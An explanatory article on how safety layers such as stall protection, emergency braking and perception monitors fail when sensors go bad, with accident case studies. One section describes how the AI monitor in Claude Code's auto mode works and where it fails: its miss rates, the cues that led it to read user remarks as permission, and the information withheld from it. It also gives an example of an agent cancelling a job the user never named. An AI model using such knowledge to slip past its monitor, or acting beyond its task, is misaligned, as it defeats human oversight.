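# What a safety layer should do when its own sensing becomes unreliable

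## What is a safety layer, and how can its sensing fail?

A safety layer is a part of a system that warns, limits or overrides to prevent harm. It is separate from the main controller, which may be a person or a computer. Aircraft, cars, chemical plants and hospital machines have safety layers, and companies now put them around AI models too. All of them depend on sensing. When ice blocks a probe or dirt covers a camera, the layer can intervene wrongly, miss a real danger, or withdraw and leave people without a protection they were relying on. Even a layer that works very well on good data may fail in these ways, so its designers have to decide in advance what it does when some of its sensing is lost or unreliable.

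Stall protection in an airliner is an example of a safety layer. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, passes a critical value. The smooth airflow over the wing then breaks up and lift drops. Small vanes on the aircraft measure this angle. On a fly-by-wire Airbus, computers turn the pilot's stick movements into electrical commands to the control surfaces, and the same computers keep the angle of attack below a limit however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick. Airbus (2023) lists similar limits on speed, pitch, bank and structural load, and reports an 89% fall in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of aircraft that have these protections. That is the manufacturer's own figure, and newer aircraft differ from older ones in other ways, so the protections may not account for the whole fall.

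Automatic emergency braking does a similar job on the road. A radar or camera detects a vehicle or pedestrian ahead, a warning sounds, and if the driver does too little, the car brakes by itself. The US federal regulation *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires this on most new light vehicles from September 2029.

The third example supervises software. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, meaning a language model that runs commands and changes files on a user's behalf. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in this mode a second model, a classifier, allows or blocks each potentially risky action before it runs. The classifier's sensing consists of the text it receives. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude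 Code* (2026) reports a trial with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so the comparison may overstate the classifier's advantage.

### Monitors and envelope enforcers

A monitor watches for danger and raises an alarm or triggers another response. An envelope enforcer keeps a system within set limits by changing or rejecting commands. Many airliners have both to protect against stalls. SKYbrary's *Stall Protection Systems (SPS)* (2025), an article in an online aviation-safety reference, contrasts the stick shaker, which rattles the control column and can be ignored by the pilot, with the stick pusher, which forces the nose down. In a car, the collision warning is the monitor and the automatic braking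 is the enforcer. Auto mode also has both. A probe scans the files and web pages the agent reads and attaches a warning to anything that looks like planted instructions, while the classifier blocks actions outright.

Bad data has different consequences for a layer that warns and one that intervenes. A pilot can check a false rattle against other instruments, but a false push moves the aircraft. But a monitor is only as useful as the response to it. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that an alarm prevents nothing unless some component has the authority to intervene.

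*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the enforcer as a function that takes the state of the system, *x*, and the main controller's command, and returns the command that the machine carries out. If the controller's command is safe, the function returns it unchanged. Otherwise, it returns the closest safe command. An enforcer of this kind, the ground-collision system on an F-16, saved a student pilot in May 2016. The student had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system rolled the wings level and pulled up.

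The guarantee holds whatever the main controller does, but it depends on the enforcer having accurate information about the state *x*. The state has to include everything that determines whether disaster is still avoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. An enforcer with the right distance and the wrong speed could classify that car as safe. A real enforcer has only an estimate of *x* from sensors, and if the estimate is wrong by more than the designers allowed for, the guarantee no longer holds.

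### False and missed interventions

A safety layer can fail by acting when there is no danger (a false intervention) or by not acting when there is (a missed intervention). The American braking rule sets limits on both. On the test track, the car must stop short of the test vehicle or mannequin, and it must not add more than 0.25 g to the driver's own braking when it encounters a harmless steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks.

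Reducing missed dangers usually increases false alarms, and vice versa. Most layers reduce their evidence to a number and act when it passes a threshold, but harmless and dangerous situations can produce the same number. For example, a gust and the beginning of a stall can both raise the angle of attack for a second. A lower threshold makes the layer act in more of the dangerous situations but also in more of the harmless ones, while a higher threshold makes it act in fewer of both.

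Anthropic's auto mode classifier shows the trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing dangerous ones. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, screens actions first, and a slower second stage then checks whatever the filter flags, using written-out reasoning. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions in a set of 52 taken from real sessions. Adding the second stage reduced false interventions to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That 17% is only about nine misses, but misses also rose, from 1.8% to 5.7%, in a set of 1,000 artificial data-theft attempts.

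The wiring of stick pushers involves a similar trade-off. According to SKYbrary, two independent computers must agree before the pusher acts, so one faulty vane should not force the nose down. The same requirement means one failed computer is enough to prevent a push the aircraft needs.

A better sensor, or a second one of a different kind, can reduce both errors at once. For a given quality of information, though, designers have to trade one error against the other, and their choice depends on how much harm each does and how often real danger occurs. The errors also have to be counted carefully. Gao and colleagues note that when an intervention prevents a failure, the alarm can easily look false afterwards, even though the absence of a failure does not make it false.

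### How sensing fails

Sensors fail in a handful of recurring ways:

- No signal: a cable breaks and the reading disappears.
- Frozen value: someone leaves the cover on a pitot tube, the forward-facing probe that supplies airspeed, and its pressure reading never moves.
- Spikes: on a Qantas Airbus A330 in 2008, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), an Australian accident report, one of three air-data units put out intermittent wrong values and the flight computers pitched the aircraft down.
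- Slow drift: a pressure gauge in a chemical plant reads a little lower every month, until the high-pressure alarm comes too late.
- Delay: a robot arm moves according to an old picture of its workspace, and a hand has entered since.
- Common-cause failure: one cause disables several redundant sensors at once, as when ice blocked pitot tubes on Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.
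- Conditions outside the design: stall warnings assume a clean wing, as SKYbrary's *Stall Warning Systems* explains, and an iced wing can stall before the warning comes.

In the last case, every part may be working properly. Learned systems are especially prone to this failure because what they can recognise depends on their training data. Gao and colleagues cite a model that judges from video whether someone has completed a task. On first-person footage, its balanced accuracy (a measure on which guessing scores 50%) fell from 99% on the training data to 62% on test data. Official tests can also leave out conditions that a system will meet in use. The American braking rule specifies tests on a dry surface with clean sensors, without rain or fog, and never towards a low sun, so even if a car passes, its buyer knows little about how it will brake in drizzle.

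For a designer, the type of sensor failure often matters less than whether it is easy to detect. When a cable breaks, the readings stop, and a simple check on timestamps, or on a "heartbeat" signal that a working sensor sends at regular intervals, will catch the failure. Frozen and drifting readings are harder to detect because they can look normal. A frozen airspeed reading in cruise looks exactly like a steady airspeed, and a drifting pressure gauge looks like a slow change in the plant's pressure. During such a failure, the safety layer keeps its full authority but acts on false readings.

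In *Stall warnings in high capacity aircraft* (2013), Australia's transport safety bureau, the ATSB, reviewed 245 reports of stall warnings and warning-system faults on larger airliners between 2008 and 2012. It judged 169 of the warnings genuine and could not classify 31. Of the remaining 45, 39 were failure messages or computer failures, and six were stick shaker activations when no stall was near. In most of the known faults, then, the system signalled that it had failed. Silent faults are harder to count, because a warning that fails to sound during a brief danger may leave nothing to report. In seven cases, the crew reported a stick shaker as spurious, but engineers later found that the system had probably been working.

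AI monitors also have both kinds of failure. An outage of the classifier's server is obvious, but a wrong "allow" looks the same as a right one. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic also deliberately withholds some information from the classifier. It removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier's decision, and it removes tool outputs because they can contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier's input does not show whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

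*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems with bodies, names five ways monitors themselves fail: incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts. Only interrupted service is likely to be obvious when it happens. The paper concludes that designers must specify how a monitor behaves when it fails, as they would any other behaviour.

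### Failing open, closed, safe and operational

The terms for what a safety layer does when it cannot check an action are older than AI and somewhat imprecise. A layer that fails open lets the action through, and one that fails closed blocks it. For example, if an agent loses contact with its classifier, the layer has failed open if the agent carries on working and failed closed if the agent has to wait.

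Neither failing open nor failing closed is safe in itself. SKYbrary prefers a stick pusher that fails by not pushing to one that pushes by mistake, and describes the first as failing safe. Such a pusher has failed open, since the pilot's commands now reach the controls unchecked, and the result is safe only while the pilot stays away from the stall. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) quote this definition in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. Their review found engineers using these words in conflicting ways, and they propose stricter meanings. A safe state is one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. A fail-safe system responds to a fault by giving up its function and moving to a defined condition that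 keeps it in a safe state. A fail-operational system keeps working at full performance. A fail-degraded system keeps working safely at reduced performance, like a car engine in limp-home mode. If no safe state is possible, the system is fail-unsafe.

These labels apply to particular combinations of faults, and one combination that the designers overlooked is enough to make a label false for the whole system. They also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. In Stolte and colleagues' example of electronic steering with two motors, motor A is fail-safe because it applies no torque when it develops a fault. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can do all the work alone, and fail-degraded if B can still steer the car safely but with less than the full torque. Airbus's protections fit this scheme. They survive any single failure, but certain multiple failures may disable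 some or all of them.

Stolte and colleagues use a definition from Kopetz, a writer on real-time computing, in which a system is fail-safe if it can detect its failures and quickly reach a safe state. The safe state is a state of the thing being controlled, not of the computer. A train can usually reach one by stopping, but an airliner at cruising height cannot reach one quickly, because its nearest safe state is on a runway that may be hours away. The aircraft as a whole therefore cannot be fail-safe, and the only acceptable response to a failure is to keep flying, with full or reduced control.

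The stall protection can still switch itself off, but the crew must then guard against a stall themselves. In November 2010 an engine on a Qantas A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore and damaged many other systems. The flight controls dropped from normal law, the rule an undamaged Airbus uses to turn stick movements into control movements, to a reduced one. The ATSB records that this removed part of the automatic stall protection, an enforcer, and brought back the stall warning, a monitor that normal law makes unnecessary.

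That exchange can reverse what a pilot should do. In a note on flight-testing its low-speed protections, Airbus (2023) advises crews in normal law who must suddenly avoid the ground to pull the stick fully back if necessary and rely on the protection. If a stall warning sounds, however, they must immediately begin stall recovery by reducing the angle of attack, because the warning may mean that the aircraft has reverted to a law without the protection. A crew that has missed the change could pull the stick back when it should push it forward. Any safety layer that can lose part of its sensing therefore raises three questions: what should it do, how should it report its condition, and how can the people who depend on it keep track of the protections they still have?

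## How can a safety layer tell that its sensors are wrong?

A safety layer cannot observe the true value directly, so it can judge a reading only by comparing it with something else. A reading is suspect if it lies outside the instrument's range, changes faster than the real quantity could, disagrees with a second sensor, or contradicts the laws of motion. With cameras and other complex sensors, the input may also be unlike anything in a model's training data. Each of these comparisons catches only failures that its designers foresaw or that show up as a disagreement.

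### Telling "low" from "broken"

The easiest sensor failures to detect are those that show in the sensor's own signal. Many transmitters in chemical plants send a pressure, temperature or level as an electric current. The sensor manufacturer Baumer describes two common scales for readings from 0 to 100%: 0 to 20 milliamps (mA) and 4 to 20 mA. On the 0 to 20 mA scale, an empty tank and a cut cable both give 0 mA, so a safety layer cannot tell them apart. On the 4 to 20 mA scale, it can, because an empty tank gives 4 mA while a cut cable still gives 0.

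A transmitter may also detect a fault in its own electronics while the cable still works, and it can then deliberately send a current outside the measuring range. Manufacturers used to choose different currents for this, which made it hard for one control system to interpret them all. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, gives examples of 3.75 and 3.6 mA at the low end and 21.75 and 23 mA at the high end. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, therefore recommended common levels in a document called NE 43. According to *NAMUR basic information*, a guide from the controller manufacturer Beckhoff, in the 2003 edition a current between 3.8 and 20.5 mA is a measurement, and a current of 3.6 mA or less, or of 21 mA or more, signals a failure.

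Suppose a gauge measures from 0 to 10 bar, so 12 mA means 5 bar. A current of 3.9 mA corresponds to slightly less than zero, which a gauge with a small calibration error might well send from an empty vessel. The safety layer treats it as a real low pressure. A current of 3.5 mA shows only that the gauge has failed, and the pressure could be anything. The gaps between the bands make it less likely that a small electrical error turns a pressure reading into a fault signal, or the reverse. According to NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021), the latest edition adds a safety margin for detecting the signal and covers how devices behave during startup. The fault levels are still in use. A Texas Instruments chip data sheet (2023, updated September 2026) requires currents below 3.6 mA and above 21 mA for signaling faults.

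Beckhoff explains that the failure signal covers faults such as a malfunctioning transmitter, bad wiring or a lost power supply. It does not cover drift, because a gauge that sends 15.2 mA, the current for 7 bar, when the true pressure is 8 bar is still sending a signal that looks normal.

Built-in self-tests have a similar weakness, because they usually test part of the instrument and not the measurement. For example, a test of a pitot probe's heater can pass while the probe is blocked. On the A330, three computers control and monitor the electric heating of the pitot probes. BEA's *Final Report* (2012), the French investigators' account of the Air France 447 accident, found no malfunction in these computers, although ice crystals had probably blocked the probes. Crystals can enter a probe faster than the heater can melt them and the drain holes can clear them, and a high enough concentration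 exceeds the conditions for which the manufacturer qualified the probe.

### Voting on airspeed

A second sensor can reveal a fault through disagreement, but it cannot show which of the two is wrong. With three sensors, two can outvote the third. The A330 has three independent systems for measuring airspeed, each with its own pitot probe, and the flight-control computers combine the three speeds. BEA describes the rule:

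1. Normally, the computers use the median, the middle of the three speeds.
2. If one speed deviates too far from the other two, they reject it and use the average of those two.
3. If the remaining two then diverge too far, the computers reject both and change to "alternate 2" law, a reduced control law without the angle-of-attack protection.

The computers also change to alternate 2 law if the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

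The table below applies the rule to invented readings in knots, with an invented tolerance for disagreement of 20 knots. The true speed is about 272 knots.

| Situation | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probes work | 272 | 274 | 271 | Use the median, 272 |
| Probe 2 ices up | 272 | 97 | 271 | Reject 97, use the average, 271.5 |
| Probe 3 then starts to ice up | 272 | rejected | 240 | Reject both, change to alternate 2 |
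| Probes 1 and 2 ice up suddenly | 97 | 99 | 272 | Voted speed plunges, change to alternate 2 |
| Probes 1 and 2 ice up gradually | 232 | 232 | 272 | Reject 272, use 232 |

The last row is the dangerous case. Suppose both iced probes lose 20 knots a second. The voted speed falls at the same rate, too slowly to trip the 30-knot check. After two seconds the correct speed differs from the other two by 40 knots, and the computers discard it. The aircraft stays in normal law with all its protections active, but they now use a false speed. The rule would let that speed keep falling as long as the two bad readings stay together and fall slowly enough. Frozen angle-of-attack sensors outvoted a correct one in the same way on a Lufthansa A321 in 2014.

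A stricter rate limit would catch icing that develops more slowly. Losing 30 knots in one second is a deceleration of about 1.6 g, far more than an airliner can produce in cruise. But a gust can change the airspeed quickly without changing the aircraft's motion over the ground, so a real change in airspeed would sometimes trip a much lower limit.

On Air France 447, two probes failed almost together. The second speed began to fall between 2:10:03.5 and 2:10:05, and the first dropped at 2:10:04 for less than a second. The third was still correct until 2:10:07, so the two wrong speeds were briefly the majority. BEA found that the flight-control computers' pitot monitoring tripped at this point and changed the control law. The timing fits the 30-knot check, because the median of two low speeds and one correct speed is a low speed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the speed on the captain's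 display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the standby and right-hand displays followed shortly afterwards. The computers detected the bad data within about a second, although the crew later stalled the aircraft.

A voting rule also needs a condition for using the sensors again. On the A330, pilots can switch the autopilot back on once two speeds agree. BEA studied 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and crews re-engaged it during the event in seven. In two of those seven, the speeds that agreed were both wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than usual when ice is the cause, because the pressure in a blocked probe tends towards that of still air, so several blocked probes can give similar low speeds.

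Validity checks can also reject good data. The A330 treats its angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the vanes need enough airflow to work. This check is meant to prevent false stall warnings, but on Air France 447 it repeatedly silenced the warning during a real stall. Designers must also decide how long a filter should ignore a suspicious value. In the 2008 Qantas upset, some of the wrong values got through the filter.

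### Comparison with a physical model

Voting cannot detect a fault when all the sensors of one kind fail in the same way. A physical model can still expose the fault, because it uses measurements of a different kind to predict what a sensor should read. The safety layer subtracts the prediction from the reading and suspects a fault when the difference, called the residual, passes a threshold.

An example from BEA shows how comparing airspeed with ground speed could reveal a blocked sensor. An A330 flies at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8, with a true airspeed of 461 knots and a 30-knot headwind, so its ground speed is 431 knots. The aircraft calculates ground speed using inertial instruments, which sense acceleration and rotation inside the fuselage, where ice cannot block them. Ice then blocks a pitot probe, the measured Mach number falls to 0.3, and the computed airspeed drops to 182 knots. Since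 the ground speed has not changed, the aircraft now calculates a tailwind of 431 − 182 = 249 knots. The computed air temperature also jumps from −54 to −31 °C, and real wind and temperature do not change this much within seconds.

A safety layer could turn this into a test by storing the last wind estimate it accepted as reliable. With a 30-knot headwind, the predicted airspeed is 431 + 30 = 461 knots, and the residual is 279 knots. Even a generous threshold of 50 knots would catch the fault, including when all three probes had iced up identically. In a related calculation after the accident, the investigators worked out the Mach number from ground speed, wind and temperature, and found that it matched the recorded Mach number well. The A330's collision-avoidance system already has this type of check for altitude. It predicts the aircraft's altitude and stops working if the altitude it receives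 differs too much from the prediction.

This check is difficult because the layer also has to estimate the wind. If it keeps updating the estimate from the same pitot probes, it mistakes a slow fault for a change in the wind. An airspeed that reads one knot lower every minute looks like a wind that changes by one knot every minute, and the residual stays close to zero. If the layer keeps the old estimate instead, the real wind will eventually change enough to cause a false alarm. The threshold also has to allow for gusts and model errors, so the check will miss sensor errors smaller than that allowance.

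### Why a model's confidence is weak evidence

A pitot probe produces one number, and physics limits what that number can be, so a safety layer can detect some wrong readings. When a neural network that interprets camera images misses a pedestrian, it still produces a valid list of objects, and the rest of the car receives no error signal.

The confidence score that a network attaches to each answer is an unreliable check, because a typical image classifier computes it only by comparing the classes it knows. The classifier gives every class a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, with no option for "neither". In a classifier for cats and dogs, raw scores of 6 for cat and 1 for dog become e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹), or 99.3% for cat. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a classifier may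 confidently mislabel an aeroplane if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. A low score is ambiguous too, since the network can also be uncertain about a familiar picture that contains both a cat and a dog.

Li and colleagues tested 14 image models, with the confidence threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed as familiar. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed. An enforcer that widens its margins when its perception model's confidence drops would not have widened them for these images.

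Training the network on an extra "unseen" class helps only if the designers guess well what kinds of unfamiliar objects it will meet. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unseen". The network then flagged bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Larger models did better but still had this problem.

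These experiments mostly concern new kinds of objects rather than sensor problems such as a dirty lens, but confidence may not be a good guide to those problems either. Engineers generally design and train networks to give the same answer when an image becomes a little noisy. Li and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to detect such changes from the network's predictions.

### How well do learned monitors work?

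A separate monitor can check a detector's internal activity rather than its final confidence score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes such a monitor for a network that detects road users in lidar data, the distance measurements from a scanning laser. The monitor reduces each channel of the network's activity to five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. A small second network then checks these statistics across four successive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, for signs that the detector has missed something. In the test data, from 150 recorded drives, the detector missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead in 918 of 6,019 frames.

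The main measure was the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad frame a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. The monitor scored 0.704, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The detector's own confidence scored 0.436, worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so the detector is more likely to recognise at least one of them with high confidence. A missed object may also produce no detection at all, and so no low confidence score to signal the miss.

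At its standard setting, the monitor caught 66% of the bad frames and falsely flagged 37% of the good ones. Because good frames are much more common, about three out of four alarms were false. At two frames a second, the monitor would falsely flag nearly 40 frames per minute of driving. Catching 95% of the bad frames meant falsely flagging 76% of the good ones. These alarms are too unreliable to trigger braking, and Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight supplementary signal, not a safety mechanism in its own right.

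*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports much better results for a monitor that uses an explicit rule, rather than learning, to check a learned pedestrian detector. The rule requires that while a pedestrian is within 30 metres ahead, the detector must report the person with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. This uses the confidence score without relying on any single value, because a sudden drop or a disappearance triggers the alarm. In one simulated run, the car turned into a low sun and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor detected that someone it had been tracking nearby had disappeared without leaving the area.

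Yang and Wang simulated 100 ordinary runs and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%. They give no false-alarm rate for the difficult runs in which the detector did not fail, although false alarms seem most likely in bad weather. They also defined a failure as a breach of the rule the monitor enforces, so a high detection rate is partly built into the test.

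In both of the missed failures, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as some other object, such as a statue, and no rule covered that error. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. But evaluating their formula requires knowing whether the object really is a pedestrian, and a monitor in a moving car does not have that information.

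Another approach is to learn the conditions in which a detector becomes unreliable. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained a monitor on weather, type of road, time of day and image qualities such as brightness and contrast. It produces rules that a person can read, for example that the detector is unreliable on city streets on a clear night when the image is very dark. These rules are useful for deciding where a car should operate, but the monitor worked poorly as an alarm. The camera detector missed something in roughly 40% of the images, and the monitor caught only about 4% of these errors, while a monitor that raised alarms at random caught about half.

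The random monitor also rejected correct output from the detector in 24% of all images, compared with 1.4% for the learned monitor. Salvi and colleagues emphasise this low rate, which any monitor that hardly ever intervenes would also have. Their monitor caught none of the misses that could have led to a collision with a stopped car, although the test set contained only about ten. Two standard classifiers that they trained for comparison did no better than random alarms at catching the detector's errors.

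Designers can also apply voting to learned perception. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a system for automated vehicles in which one monitor compares the outputs of different AI models and another flags scenes unlike the training data. Both monitors worked in a first evaluation, but it was qualitative and gave no detection or false-alarm rates. The automatic switch to a simpler fallback has not yet been validated. Different models may also make the same mistake, especially if they learned from similar data or use the same camera. Tesla and other carmakers already use detectors for degraded camera views.

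The results cannot be ranked because each study defines a failure differently and one used only simulation. Still, the monitor with the narrowest task had the best figures. The lidar monitor had to detect any missed road user in real recordings, and most of its alarms were false.

Combining methods helps when they fail in different circumstances, but some faults can pass several checks at once. Suppose sediment slowly blocks a pipe that connects two pressure gauges to a vessel. Both output currents stay between 4 and 20 mA, both gauges pass their self-tests, neither reading jumps, and the two readings agree. A model that predicts the pressure from temperature and flow could reveal the blockage, but only if an engineer has built one and set its threshold tightly enough. Otherwise, the fault may stay hidden until a technician inspects the pipe, or until the pressure rises and the safety layer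 fails to respond.

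## What happens when a protection acts on bad data?

Between 2008 and 2019, bad angle-of-attack readings played a part in three fatal airliner crashes and two serious upsets. All five aircraft had computers that could use those readings to push the nose down. On four of the flights, they did so when the wing was not close to a stall. On the fifth, the crew slowed the aircraft to test the protection, and it never triggered. Investigators established what the sensors reported on these flights and why the computers accepted it.

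### Qantas 72: spikes that outlasted a filter

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air-data units began to send spikes, or momentary wrong values. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor was probably labelling values of one quantity as another, so a different measurement could be sent as an angle of attack. The unit marked its data on the aircraft's attitude and motion as invalid, but it sent its angle of attack and airspeed as valid, without a fault message.

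The flight-control computers had a filter for this kind of error. They normally used the average of angle-of-attack readings 1 and 2, and compared all three for consistency. If reading 1 or 2 moved far from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. The filter blocked nearly all spikes, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true angle is 2° and unit 1 sends a spike of 50°. The computers hold 2° for the next 1.2 seconds, and another spike after 0.6 seconds has no effect. But if a spike arrives just as the 1.2 seconds run out, the computers average 50° and 2° and get 26°, which looks like a deep stall.

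About two minutes after the first spikes, the computers commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The aircraft pitched to 8.4° below the horizon and lost 650 feet. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The pilots returned the aircraft to its altitude each time, but they could not rule out a third pitch-down, and they diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

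The design had passed peer reviews, a formal safety assessment, tests and simulations in 1991 and 1992. None of them covered frequent spikes from one unit, because nobody had seen a unit fail that way. The unit's built-in tests checked for almost every fault that its makers and Airbus had thought of.

As a stopgap, Airbus told crews within eight days to switch off the affected unit when a particular fault message appeared. It then changed the software. The ATSB (2011) describes a new algorithm that has no 1.2-second memory and checks each angle-of-attack signal for inconsistency and oscillation. If it finds a problem, it rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. The old filter treated every spike as a separate event and went back to using the unit's data afterwards. In all three known cases, the fault continued until someone shut the unit down, so a unit that had produced one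 spike was likely to produce more. The same unit on the same aircraft had already failed this way in 2006, without an upset.

### Lufthansa 1829: a frozen reading and a moving limit

On Qantas 72, two good sensors were available to contradict the bad one. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 carrying 109 people was left with only one good sensor after it took off from Bilbao in rain. According to the interim report by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU (2015), the other two angle-of-attack sensors froze eight minutes after take-off, at about 19,500 feet and −35 °C. From then on, the computers calculated an angle of attack of about 4.5°, whatever the aircraft did.

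Their check compared each reading with the average of all three and rejected any unit that strayed too far from it. In a steady climb the true angle was presumably also close to 4.5°, so all three passed. As long as units 1 and 2 passed, the protection used only their readings, and unit 3 served for comparison.

The frozen reading became dangerous because the angle at which the protection takes over, which Airbus calls *alpha prot*, falls as the Mach number rises. At Mach 0.675, alpha prot was 4.2°, slightly below the frozen reading. The protection did not activate at first because its threshold is one degree higher with the autopilot on. When the co-pilot noticed something odd about the speed display and switched the autopilot off, the protection activated at once and lowered the nose.

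The nose-down order continued because the angle-of-attack reading from the frozen vanes stayed at 4.5° as the nose dropped. With working vanes, the measured angle would have fallen too, ending the order. The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet lower than where the descent began.

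Pulling back on the stick worked because the protection still allowed a high enough angle of attack. With the stick released, the computers aim for alpha prot. With the stick fully back, they aim for a higher angle, *alpha max*, which was 5.8° when the dive began. To stop the nose from dropping, a pilot had to pull far enough to command 4.5°, the angle the computers already measured. As the Mach number rose, both limits fell, and commanding 4.5° took more stick. Once the aircraft was level at Mach 0.79, the captain had to hold the stick about two-thirds of the way back. If alpha max had fallen below 4.5°, even pulling the stick fully back would not have been enough. AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) reported a later warning from EASA, the European regulator, that in the worst case full aft stick could not stop the nose-down order.

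The computers' vote to reject unit 3's correct reading did not start the dive. It came about a minute after the nose began to drop, according to the BFU's report, and the protection had not been using that reading. The Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* explains the event as two similar wrong values outvoting a correct one, which is right about the check but does not account for the start of the dive. A better check would have had to detect that the two readings in use had stopped changing.

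The rejection also made the fault harder to diagnose, because a maintenance display showed a fault message for sensor 3, the only one that worked. No handbook procedure fitted, so the crew reset two computers, without effect, and exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians on the ground. The technicians first suggested switching off unit 3 if necessary, which the crew tried without success. The technicians then looked at the angle-of-attack values and suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. Fifty-five minutes after the dive began, the crew switched off unit 2. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so they now had only one unit left and changed to alternate law, which removed the protection. The captain no longer had to pull back, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely in Munich.

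On 8 December 2014, Airbus instructed crews to disable the protection if it activates abnormally, by switching off two of the three air-data units. EASA's emergency directive (2014) made this procedure mandatory a day later and took effect on 11 December, without the usual full public consultation. The American version, the US Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes*, attributes the jam to water that froze under part of the vane and notes that the aircraft pitched down "per design".

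The lasting fix was to the hardware. A later US Department of Transportation rule required airlines to replace certain sensors, and to inspect others and test their heating. EASA (2019) required the emergency procedure to be removed from the manuals of modified aircraft, but confirmed that it was still useful on unmodified ones.

### XL Airways 888T: testing a protection that could not trigger

Six years before the Lufthansa flight, the same fault on a similar aircraft had caused the opposite failure. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France for a series of checks before XL Airways Germany was due to return it to its owner, Air New Zealand. Two XL Airways pilots flew the aircraft, and an Air New Zealand pilot sat behind them with the list of checks.

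Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without protecting the angle-of-attack sensors. Albright (2016), a case study that reproduces the French investigators' findings, reports that water got into sensors 1 and 2. It froze within two minutes during cruise, jamming both sensors at nearly identical angles of about 4°. The readings agreed, and no warning appeared.

One item on the list was a test of the stall protection. The pilot slows the aircraft until the angle of attack reaches alpha prot, keeps pulling back, and confirms that the computers prevent it from exceeding alpha max. Because alpha prot is higher at low Mach numbers, the frozen reading of about 4° was now well below it. The true angle rose as the aircraft slowed, but the reading did not change. A reading stuck near 4° therefore triggered the protection wrongly at Mach 0.675 on the Lufthansa aircraft, but kept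 it from triggering when it was needed at low speed on this aircraft.

The display of limit speeds was wrong too, in a way that made the fault hard to see. A strip beside the airspeed shows the speed at which the aircraft will reach alpha prot. In a simplified calculation, lift is proportional to the speed squared times the angle of attack α, counted from the angle at which the wing gives no lift. Lift has to equal weight in level flight, so the speed for alpha prot is

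V_prot = V × √(α ÷ α_prot)

where V is the present speed. Normally α rises as V falls, and V_prot stays where it is. If α is frozen, the square root is a constant and V_prot falls together with V. With an invented constant of 0.6, the mark stands at 108 knots when the aircraft flies at 180, and at 72 knots when it flies at 120. The aircraft can never slow down to the mark. The French investigators found this pattern in the data: the displayed limits were too low and directly proportional to the airspeed.

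A different check, based on a physical model, did detect the fault even though two sensors gave the same wrong value. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. The two estimates differed, and the crew received a message to check the gross weight. But they did not notice the message, which was about weight and appeared on a display that pilots use for flight planning.

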